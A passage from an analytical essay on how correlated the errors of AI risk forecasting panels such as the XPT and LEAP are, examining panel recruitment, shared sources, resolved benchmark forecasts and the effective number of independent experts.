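| Kallen and Cooke, office rents | 5 | 16 | Above or below the truth | 0.32 |
| Cooke, 40 panels on various subjects | 698 in total | 586 in total | Percentile at which the truth fell | 0.39 |
| Kallen and Cooke, nuclear safety | 8 | 23 | Above or below the truth | 0.55 |
| Diebold and colleagues, inflation | About 40 per survey | 219 surveys | Errors | 0.58–0.65 |
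| Diebold and colleagues, growth | About 40 per survey | 219 surveys | Errors | 0.80–0.84 |

A ρ between about 0.3 and 0.85 is therefore plausible for experts in a single field. A hundred experts are equivalent to 3.3 independent ones if ρ is 0.3, and to 1.2 if it is 0.85. The lower value of ρ is less secure because it relies on measures that ignore constant bias and, for office rents, the size of each error.

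AI risk could fall outside this range. Economists find out every quarter how accurate their forecasts were, so they can notice that they are always too optimistic. Someone estimating the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 gets no such feedback, so a shared bias can last indefinitely and could raise ρ a lot. For example, if two experts' errors have a ρ of 0.5 and both then acquire the same constant bias as large as their typical error, ρ rises to 0.75.

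The horizon for AI risk is also far longer, since the economic forecasts in the table reach only one year ahead. Between one and four quarters ahead, the average squared error for inflation grew by two thirds, while ρ went from 0.58 to 0.63 with no steady trend. ρ for growth showed no steady trend either. Extrapolating from this to a horizon of more than seventy years would be rash.

The third difference is the lack of past cases, which could raise or lower ρ. Growth forecasters can check their models against decades of data, and many end up with similar models and similar errors. AI risk experts have no past AI catastrophe to check theirs against, so they may reason in more varied ways, as inflation forecasters do, and have a lower ρ. Or they may all rely on the same few arguments and historical analogies, which would act like a small set of highly correlated cues.

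The Delft panels are probably the closest comparison, since organisers set up such panels for questions with little data. But the correlations come from the calibration questions, which have known answers. Applying them to the other questions means assuming that experts' errors are equally correlated on both.

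## What do members of AI risk panels have in common?

Looking at what AI experts share is another way to judge how correlated their errors might be. Panel organisers may have invited similar people, or similar people may have accepted invitations (selection). Members may have learned from one another before or during the panel (influence). They may also have used the same facts and arguments without having met (common evidence).

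These routes overlap. Someone might read an argument about AI risk, find it convincing, take a job among people who agree, and join a panel because a colleague suggested it. The routes are still worth separating because they need different remedies. Inviting new people helps with selection, but it does much less if the new members all read the same few reports.

### Who is invited and who accepts

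Many of the people who worry most about AI have some connection to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with available resources. Murphy and colleagues found such ties among 28% of the experts who answered the first survey of LEAP, the monthly panel that began in 2025, compared with 14% of the people originally invited.

The definition was deliberately broad. It covers anyone who publicly endorses effective altruism, describes themselves as affiliated with or adjacent to it, or has ever had funding ties to it, directly or through an employer. It also covers anyone whose work focuses on AI safety, global catastrophic risks or existential risks. A researcher who tests AI models for dangerous behaviour would therefore count even if they dislike the movement. The panel's organisers might also count, because Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with roots in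 the movement, helped pay for the research. Murphy and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds.

The same definition applies to both percentages, so the gap between them is still informative. Other groups were under-represented:

| Characteristic | Original invitation list | Answered first survey | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
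| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |

People with ties to effective altruism would have been about 2.4 times as likely to take part as people without them if everyone who answered had come from the original list. But the organisers later widened the search and also let invitees recommend others, so some of the gap may come from those additions.

The recommendations produced 172 further invitations. To qualify, a recommended person had to meet the criteria for another part of the sample or have more than 1,000 academic citations (300 for a doctoral student or postgraduate researcher). This filter excluded only seven of those who enrolled. The rest were well qualified, averaging 11.6 years of experience, but citations don't show whether someone thinks independently of the colleague who recommended them. People tend to recommend people they know and respect,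 who often share their views. Comparing recommended members' forecasts with those of the people who recommended them would show whether this happened here.

Even without recommendations, the panel would have come from a fairly small pool, because the organisers wanted experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. Of the 119 policy experts, 75 work at 17 organisations, and 30 of the 41 computer science professors are at top-20 institutions.

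In the 2022 XPT, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters reported having attended an effective altruism meetup. LEAP used a different test, so comparing its 28% with the 42% doesn't show which panel was closer to the movement. Within the XPT, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The gap in meetup attendance doesn't establish why these estimates differed, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to attend, and the 42% includes experts on climate, nuclear weapons and disease.

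*The Extinction Tournament* (2023), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, also compares two groups of forecasters. In summer 2022, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the chance of a global catastrophe at 30%, while the XPT superforecasters put it at 9% on a similar question. Alexander suggests that the Metaculus figure may be higher because the site is especially popular with people who take such risks seriously. The wording of the questions may also have contributed, but it seems unlikely to explain all of a threefold gap between two groups of keen forecasters.

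Selection doesn't always favour the same opinions. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2014 survey by Müller and Bostrom in which people working on theoretical AI were more likely to respond and more concerned about harm. In AI Impacts' first survey, from 2016, respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than nonrespondents, and these traits correlated with more optimistic views about when human-level machine intelligence would arrive.

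### What reweighting can test

Murphy and colleagues used raking, a standard method in opinion polling, to check whether this kind of selection had affected LEAP's results. Raking gives each respondent a weight and keeps adjusting the weights until the panel resembles the invited population on chosen characteristics. These included age, gender, experience, education, continent, employment at a top lab and ties to effective altruism. The adjustment cut the average weight of members with ties to effective altruism by more than half.

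The panel's forecasts changed very little. In each of the first three waves, the median shift across the experts' forecasts was zero. The largest shift was 0.38 standard deviations of the experts' answers.

The headline forecasts do not depend on the 28% of panel members who had ties to effective altruism, so a reader who distrusts the movement need not dismiss the whole panel for that reason.

But the test isn't very sensitive. Suppose every member with such ties is 10 points too high on some question and everyone else is exactly right. Cutting those members' weight from 28% of the panel to 12% reduces the error in the average from 2.8 points to 1.2, a change of only 1.6 points, even though the two groups are 10 points apart.

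Similarly, a gap of half a standard deviation between the groups would move the average by only 0.08 of a standard deviation. In the first wave, a quarter of the shifts were downward by at least 0.07, so the groups could differ moderately on some questions. This comparison is rough because raking adjusts several characteristics at once and the published forecasts are mostly medians.

Reweighting the two groups wouldn't reveal an error that they share. If members with and without ties all forecast 60 and the true value is 40, every set of weights gives 60. The forecast could therefore stay the same even if the correlation between members' errors were close to 1.

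Raking makes the panel resemble the people on the invitation list, so it can't correct for the absence of people the organisers never thought of inviting. It also adjusts only for recorded characteristics. Fewer than one in ten people in the full sampling frame had taken part by the time of the paper. If those who accepted were more excited about AI than others of the same age, profession and background, the weights wouldn't correct for the difference.

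Another limitation is that LEAP's first three waves covered topics such as mathematics benchmarks, driverless taxis, electricity use and drug discovery. People with and without ties to effective altruism might easily agree about driverless taxis but disagree sharply about extinction, where the movement's distinctive arguments matter most.

### Who learns from whom

The XPT encouraged its members to persuade one another, but experts and superforecasters mostly couldn't persuade each other. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, no amount of discussion could change minds on either side. The institute contacted a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most still hadn't changed their minds.

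Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the format was partly to blame. The organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions and asked each member to work on at least 15, which left little time for the few points on which the two sides differed. The debate probably added little shared error across the two groups, but it also did little to remove any errors members had brought with them.

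McCluskey's own account shows how people can acquire such errors. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, that he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who thought recent AI progress was hype. When he met them in the tournament, he wasn't prepared to explain why he disagreed. (He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a small part of the tournament.)

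On long-range questions, the XPT rewarded members for predicting other members' answers. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting superforecasters' answers, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers. The Forecasting Research Institute said this might be because superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

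Outside panels, co-authorship records give a rough indication of who influences whom. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used these records to study two research communities: AI safety, which concentrates on controlling advanced systems and preventing catastrophe, and AI ethics, which concentrates on fairness, accountability and harms that are already happening. From the proceedings of twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they selected 6,442 relevant papers and sorted them by keyword. Only 609 of them contained keywords from both fields.

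They then mapped the co-authorships among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the figure would have been about half.

Half of these authors had work matching both sets of keywords, so the 83.1% depends partly on how they were counted. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were within their own field. The three percentages are consistent only if every author in the calculation belongs to one field or the other, so the mixed authors must have been left out or assigned to one field. Either choice could make the fields look more divided than they are.

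Roytburg and Miller also found that a few people connect the two communities. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, however the fields are labelled. Better evidence of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

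A panel recruited entirely from AI safety would therefore contain many people who share colleagues, and adding ethics researchers would bring in people who have mostly learned from different people. LEAP mixes the two groups to some extent. Its policy experts include staff of AI Now and Data & Society, which work mainly on present-day harms, and staff of GovAI and the Future of Life Institute, which pay more attention to catastrophic risks. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge, though, that co-authorship measures direct collaboration and misses other kinds of intellectual exchange. Researchers who are far apart in the co-authorship network may still have read the same papers.

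### A few much-used sources

The XPT's organisers gave members seven earlier estimates of AI risk as background: 5%, 10%, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. Four are identical, and several came from people connected with effective altruism, so they were hardly seven separate pieces of evidence.

The AI experts' final median of 3% is close to most of the figures on the list, as we would expect if the list had anchored them. But the superforecasters had the same list and ended up at 0.38%, so the list can't have determined the answers on its own. The list may also have held some estimates down. One participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others saw the highest figures as the "doomer" position and didn't want to go above them.

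There is evidence that cues of this kind can greatly change the answers of people who know little about a subject. In a separate survey of the general public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people were asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds and given different examples. Experts may well be less affected.

The 10% is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, from his book *The Precipice* (2020), of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe over roughly a hundred years. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The XPT question covered a narrower outcome, AI causing extinction or leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100, so anyone who started from Ord's figure had to decide how much to lower it.

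Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, reached his 5% by multiplying six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones. They are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build advanced AI systems that plan and act (65%), that there will be strong incentives to do so (80%), that it will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways (40%), that some will seek power with very damaging results (65%), that this will permanently disempower humanity (40%), and that this will be an existential catastrophe (95%):

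$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

One XPT participant recalled, without checking, that about an eighth of their group had imitated Carlsmith's forecast using their own numbers. Anyone who does this has thought about every step, so the result is partly their own, but the structure strongly influences it. Six steps at 50% each give 1.6%, and at 70% each they give 12%. A person who is unsure about every step and stays near the middle of the scale will land within a few percentage points of Carlsmith's estimate, whatever the true risk is. If the six steps leave out some route to catastrophe, every estimate that uses them will too.

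A model can affect a panel's results even if no member chooses to use it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published the "biological anchors" model. It estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system by comparison with biological quantities, such as the computation performed by a human brain, and then estimates when developers could afford that much. The Forecasting Research Institute put some of the XPT superforecasters' predictions into this model and obtained a 3% chance that the necessary computation would be attainable by 2030. The superforecasters supplied only some of the inputs, so any mistakes in the rest of the model also affect the 3%, and adding more forecasters wouldn't have reduced that effect.

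By the time LEAP started, panelists had newer evidence. One expert who expected rapid progress cited METR, an organisation that estimates the length of task an AI model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The expert said METR's results implied that this length was growing four- to tenfold every year, so AI would be doing weeks or months of work by the late 2020s. Murphy and colleagues thought this growth rate was probably about right but very uncertain, and that it varied between kinds of work. We can't tell from one quotation how many panelists relied on METR. Those who did all depended on its choice of tasks, so their forecasts will be wrong in the same direction if progress on those tasks is a poor guide to progress on other work.

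The clearest case in LEAP of experts depending on a single source involves a January 2025 interview. In it, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, and that we would see it within a year or a year and a half. Among experts who thought AI was likely to solve such a problem or substantially help to solve one, his remark was the most common reason given. They couldn't check it, so if Hassabis was too optimistic, they all were. Experts with low forecasts mostly didn't mention the remark or dismissed it as a corporate pronouncement. One cited the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who had said that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

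Panel members also share the historical data that LEAP's organisers supply with many questions. Experts who expected AI to spread quickly through physics, materials science and medicine often extrapolated from figures for 2018 to 2022, when the use of AI in published research roughly tripled.

### Same reading, different conclusions

Members of AI risk panels have usually read Ord, Carlsmith, Cotra and METR. These sources are popular partly because they are among the few attempts to quantify the risk, and an expert who has read them should usually be more accurate than one who hasn't.

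The XPT provides some evidence that using the same information can be a sign of competence. *The Extinction Tournament* points out that experts and superforecasters gave similar answers where there was clear past data, such as on global warming or how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They had extrapolated sensibly from the same record. Their large disagreements were about events with no precedent, such as a global nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe. An organiser who removed everyone familiar with the standard sources would lose competent answers to questions with clear past data and might gain nothing on the unprecedented ones.

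People who have read the same things can also disagree about what follows from them. One LEAP expert wrote that the two and a half years since the release of ChatGPT didn't justify expecting rapid progress over the next five. Another described the progress of the last three years as "qualitatively immense" and thought that highly autonomous systems could follow. Some experts emphasized that driverless taxi service was more than doubling every year, while others thought it needed so much adjustment for each new city that its success in Phoenix would not easily carry over to New York.

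Experts who share sources may not make correlated errors. In Broomell and Budescu's model, a cue that raises one judge's answer will normally raise the others' too, but LEAP's experts sometimes treat the same evidence as a reason for opposite conclusions. Their errors could then be much less correlated than their reading lists suggest. Their disagreement doesn't prove this, because experts who interpret the same trend differently can still all make forecasts that are too low.

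## Have AI experts erred in the same direction?

Most panelists guessed too low on the resolved questions about AI capabilities. AI panels now have a few dozen resolved questions in all, and these can help show whether AI experts make the same mistakes, which a reading list can't settle.

### How resolved questions reveal shared error

The rule that members' average squared error equals the panel's squared error plus the spread takes only a few lines to prove. Call a member's estimate $x_i$, the panel's average $c$ and the true value θ. Then

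$$x_i - \theta = (x_i - c) + (c - \theta)$$

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is $2(c-\theta)$ times the average of $x_i - c$, which is zero because $c$ is the average of the estimates. That leaves

$$\text{mean}\,(x_i-\theta)^2 = (c-\theta)^2 + \text{mean}\,(x_i-c)^2$$

Krogh and Vedelsby derived this for committees of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994), and called the spread "ambiguity". They pointed out that a million identical networks contain no more information than one. Since the panel's squared error can't be negative, the members' average squared error is at least as large as the spread. Wide disagreement therefore guarantees that the typical member is far from the correct answer, but Krogh and Vedelsby note that members can also agree closely and all be far from it.

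Scott Page, of the University of Michigan, applies the same identity to crowds of people and calls it the diversity prediction theorem: the crowd's error equals the average error minus the diversity. The exact equality depends on squaring the errors. With many other measures of distance, the average answer still beats an answer picked at random, in expectation, according to *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023).

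Under the theorem, a more diverse panel can be less accurate, because a new member changes the average individual error as well as the spread. Suppose five people forecast 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and the truth is 90. Replacing the person who said 60 with someone who says 0 raises the spread from 200 to 296 but moves the panel's average further from the truth, from 40 to 28. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes a similar criticism of related theorems on group problem-solving, arguing that enthusiasm for diversity has obscured the role of ability.

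For measuring shared error, the useful quantity is a ratio. The effective number of experts is the members' average squared error divided by the squared error of the panel's average, with both averaged over many questions. Here are the original five forecasts with two different true values:

| True value | Members' average squared error | Panel's squared error | Spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
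| 90 | 2,700 | 2,500 | 200 | 1.08 |
| 45 | 225 | 25 | 200 | 9 |

One question can't show how many independent forecasters a panel is worth, because the result depends on how close the truth happens to be to the panel's average. The same five answers are worth 1.08 independent forecasters if the truth is 90, but appear to be worth nine if it is 45, which is near their average.

With several questions, an analyst has to average the errors before dividing. Treating the two rows as two questions gives 1,462.5 divided by 1,262.5, or 1.16, whereas averaging the two ratios would give a meaningless 5.04. Large errors dominate this calculation, so the analyst first has to put questions about dollars, percentages and tonnes on a common scale.

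### The 2022 tournament

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the XPT on the 38 questions whose answers were known by then. Four of them concerned AI test results. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved the standard for in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

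| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI did better than either group expected on all four, and the superforecasters were further off each time.

Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. This may be partly because the experts expected more technological change in general. They were closer than the superforecasters on AI but further off on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had forecast $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines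 that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

Combining forecasts helped. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 84th percentile. So the members did have private errors for the median to cancel. But even the median didn't clearly beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. (Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits simple algorithms.)

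Forecasters had underestimated AI's performance on tests before. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a forecasting platform. The forecasters expected AI to score 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by mid-2022, and it scored 50.3%. In the next round, described in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), the MMLU result again fell far outside Hypermind's predicted range, but Steinhardt's own forecasts and those on Metaculus did well. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

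Some of these shared errors had mundane causes. One participant in both projects recalled that Hypermind's interface had limited how wide a forecast could be, and suspected that displaying current scores lowered uninformed forecasters' predictions. In the XPT's first stage, superforecasters put the 95th percentile of their MATH forecast for 2024 at 55%. They had missed a July 2022 result from the model Minerva, which raised the record from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt thinks some of them may have run out of time.

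### LEAP so far

LEAP's members made their forecasts in 2025 and 2026, after all of this, and many were still too low:

| Question | Median expert | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| FrontierMath, research-style mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
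| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours 24 minutes by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |

The programming figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which credits it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives 53% by the end of 2025. Either way, AI reached the experts' 2030 forecast about five years early. The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The median expert's forecast of 14% for 2026 equals about two problems, so it was about three problems too low.

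FrontierMath is the clearest case of experts erring in the same direction. Murphy and colleagues report that only 23% of the experts had a central forecast of 90% or more for 2030. According to Todd, the record was already 94% in September 2026, and it can only rise. So roughly three quarters of the panel were too low, which was clear more than three years before 2030. The public's median forecast was even further off, at 50%.

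The METR question, about how long a software task an AI model can complete 80% of the time, has not yet been resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. By 8 May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had more than doubled it, almost reaching the median forecasts of experts and superforecasters (both 3.5 hours) with over seven months left in the year. Both forecasts will probably prove too low.

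Todd, who is a LEAP panelist, lists two further underestimates. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected generative AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

The second of these may be partly due to the outdated 2% baseline that panelists saw. The 4% forecast is double that figure. If they had doubled the revised 4.1% instead, their forecast would have been 8.2%, which is too high. In that case, the direction of the whole panel's error would have depended on a single background figure.

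LEAP's members didn't forecast too low on every question. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. Their forecast on mathematics is harder to score. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have solved one, but mathematicians haven't yet validated the solution. If it holds up, the experts who relied on the same optimistic interview with Demis Hassabis will have been more accurate than those who dismissed it, although the claim came from a rival company.

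### Forecasters who expected faster progress

The errors don't all point the same way once the comparison includes people outside these panels. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, mostly junior, whom the organisers recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Here are their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

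| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

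Two forecasts were almost exactly right, three were clearly too low and two were too high. This group's errors on benchmarks were much less consistently in one direction than those in the XPT or LEAP, though it underestimated revenue by nearly half.

*AI 2027*, a more aggressive forecast published in 2025, erred in the opposite direction. It described a scenario in which AI advanced to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised their estimate to about 75%. They were grading their own project, but the result isn't flattering enough to suggest much bias. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's annual revenue at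 that time at around $65 billion.

AI forecasters have not all erred in the same direction. Those who expected very fast progress were often about right or somewhat too high on capabilities, while the typical XPT or LEAP member was too low. Averaging forecasts from both groups would have cancelled some of the error that remains in each group's own average.

### How many surprises were there?

The XPT's four AI misses may share one cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models. Steinhardt gives an example from 2023, when GPT-4 held the record on MMLU and a version of GPT-4 with extra training held the record on MATH. Anyone who failed to foresee GPT-4 was likely to be wrong about both benchmarks.

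This matters a great deal for how badly the forecasters did. If the four questions were unrelated, the experts' probabilities would imply a chance of

$$0.214 \times 0.25 \times 0.435 \times 0.086 \approx 0.002$$

that all four outcomes would happen, or 1 in 500. If a single development tended to produce all four together, the chance could be as high as the smallest of the four probabilities, 8.6%, or about 1 in 12. A 1-in-500 result would be strong evidence that the experts' probabilities were wrong. A 1-in-12 result could easily be bad luck. For the superforecasters, the corresponding figures are about 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 43, so they look too low on either reading.

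The formula for correlated experts gives a rough estimate of how many independent questions 38 correlated ones are worth. If the surprises on any two questions have a correlation of 0.06, the average that Cooke found between questions on the Delft panels, 38 questions count as about 12 independent ones. At 0.2, they count as fewer than five. The true correlation for the XPT is unknown, but it is surely higher between two AI benchmarks than between an AI benchmark and the price of hydrogen.

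The LEAP comparisons have a different weakness. A forecast for 2030 can be proved too low as soon as AI passes it, but it can't be proved too high until 2030. Checking LEAP's long-range forecasts today can therefore reveal only underestimates, even if half the forecasts are too high. Questions that have reached their deadlines, such as the 38 from the XPT, don't have this problem.

The most likely explanation for this record, at least for superforecasters and the typical LEAP expert, is a persistent tendency to underestimate benchmark scores. One unlucky surprise doesn't explain all the misses. Forecasters were too low on MATH in 2022, on several benchmarks by 2025, and on FrontierMath, which they forecast after seeing the earlier misses. Some XPT members had even cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning against underestimating progress.

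### From capabilities to catastrophe

The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on much besides capabilities. If AI is advancing faster than these panels thought, the danger may be greater or closer, but that doesn't establish that they also underestimate the risk.

In Carlsmith's six-step estimate, an expert could have been far too low on the first step, whether advanced AI will be feasible, and too high on the third, the difficulty of building systems that don't seek power. Raising the first step from 65% to 100% increases the final estimate from about 5% to 7.9%, and then lowering the third from 40% to 25% brings it back to 4.9%. Benchmark results bear most directly on the first step, and mathematics test scores can't show whether 25% or 40% is closer to the truth on the third.

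In Epoch AI's survey, too, accurate forecasts of benchmarks didn't guarantee accurate forecasts of AI's effects. The same people who predicted FrontierMath results almost perfectly gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025, which it did. They also expected about three times as much public concern about technology as there was. The first error understated AI's effects and the second overstated them.

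The XPT offers a more direct test, because the same people answered both kinds of question. If people who underestimated AI also tended to underestimate risk, the members who were most accurate on short-range questions might have given systematically higher estimates of catastrophe. But the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-range accuracy and beliefs about each long-term risk. This is weak evidence against a link, because most of the 38 short-range questions weren't about AI, and a score from so few independent questions is a noisy measure of skill. The test could easily have missed a modest relationship.

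## How many independent viewpoints does an AI risk panel contain?

Nobody can yet measure the error correlation (ρ) of an AI panel on questions about catastrophe. On shorter-range questions, an organiser who had every member's individual forecasts could calculate it, but the published results described above are medians, ranges and accuracy scores, which aren't enough. Estimates of how many independent experts an AI panel is equivalent to therefore rest on indirect evidence: correlations from other fields, how much members disagree compared with how uncertain they each are, how their beliefs cluster, and the reasons they give.

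### Borrowing a correlation from other fields

The simplest approach is to assume a value of ρ and put the sizes of the main AI panels into the formula for the effective number of experts. The results are arithmetic, not measurements:

| Panel | Members | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collaboration | 22 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| XPT experts | 80 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
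| LEAP experts | 339 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| AI Impacts, latest survey | 1,580 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

If ρ is 0.3 or more, the four panels are worth almost the same, although the largest has 72 times as many members as the smallest. Over the range of ρ seen in other fields, about 0.3 to 0.85, each panel would be worth between 1.2 and 3.3 independent experts. LEAP would be worth 20 independent experts only if ρ were below 0.05.

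This approach assumes that AI experts resemble experts on rents, nuclear safety and inflation. It also assumes that every pair of members is equally correlated. That is surely false for the adversarial collaboration, because its members were on two opposing sides.

### Disagreement compared with members' own uncertainty

A panel's own answers contain some information about ρ. The members' average squared error equals the panel's squared error plus the spread. By the formula for correlated experts, the panel's squared error is also the members' average squared error multiplied by [1+(n−1)ρ]/n. Combining the two and solving for ρ gives

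$$\rho = 1 - \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\text{spread}}{\text{members' average squared error}}$$

where both the spread and the squared error are averages over many questions. In a large panel n/(n−1) is almost exactly 1, so ρ is roughly one minus the ratio of the spread to the squared error. For the five test-score forecasts from the start, the full formula again gives 0.82.

Organisers know the spread as soon as the answers are in. They don't know the squared error until the questions resolve, but they can ask members how large they expect it to be. LEAP does this on many numerical questions by asking for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. Murphy and colleagues fit a smooth probability distribution to each member's three numbers and then mix all the distributions into one. The variance of the mixture has two parts:

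$$\text{total variance} = \text{average of members' own variances} + \text{variance of members' means}$$

Across all the questions where the variance can be split, the uncertainty that panel members report accounts for 49% of it and disagreement between members accounts for 51%.

Suppose LEAP's members are calibrated, so that their squared errors turn out to be as large as their ranges imply. The spread and the squared error would then be about equal, and ρ would be about zero. The members would be making almost entirely private errors, and their average would be extremely accurate. (Strictly speaking, perfect calibration is impossible here, because the members' average squared error can't be smaller than the spread, and 49 is smaller than 51. They must be at least slightly overconfident.)

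If the members are more than slightly overconfident, ρ rises quickly. The spread is fixed once the answers are in, so any squared error beyond it has to be shared. Starting from the 49% and 51%, further arithmetic gives:

| True squared error, as a multiple of what members state | Share of 25th–75th percentile ranges that contain the truth | ρ | Effective number of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 48% | 0.05 | 19 |
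| 1.5 | 42% | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.65 | 1.5 |

(The second column assumes normally distributed errors. A calibrated member's ranges would contain the truth 50% of the time.)

LEAP's experts could therefore be equivalent to nineteen independent people if their middle ranges contain the truth 48% of the time, or to two if the figure is 37%. Unresolved questions can't settle this, since an overconfident forecaster and a calibrated one may give the same range. The early misses on mathematics and programming benchmarks suggest some overconfidence, but they are too few and too closely related to show how much. As more questions reach their deadlines, counting how often the ranges contain the truth should narrow the possibilities a lot.

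On some questions, panel members disagree so much that they must have underestimated their errors, whatever the outcome. LEAP's experts forecast what share of new drug sales in 2030 would come from drugs discovered with AI. In the mixture of their forecasts, disagreement between experts made up 59% of the variance and the experts' own uncertainty made up 41%. Their average squared error will therefore be at least 1.44 times what their forecasts implied. On a question about driverless taxis, disagreement made up 47% and uncertainty 53%, which is compatible with calibration.

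The method is weak in the tails. Half of each member's distribution lies below the 25th percentile or above the 75th, where the member gave no numbers, so the fitted curve determines its shape there. Variance depends heavily on extreme values, so a different family of curves could change the 49% noticeably. Murphy and colleagues caution that results in the tails are less reliable.

A panel of economists gives a very different picture. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked about 60 economists for 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of several US economic indicators and split the variance in a similar way. The last two columns below are again further arithmetic, and assume that the economists are calibrated:

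| Economists' forecast | Disagreement | Own uncertainty | ρ | Effective number of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median household income, 2030 | 7% | 93% | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| GDP growth, 2030 | 16% | 84% | 0.80 | 1.2 |
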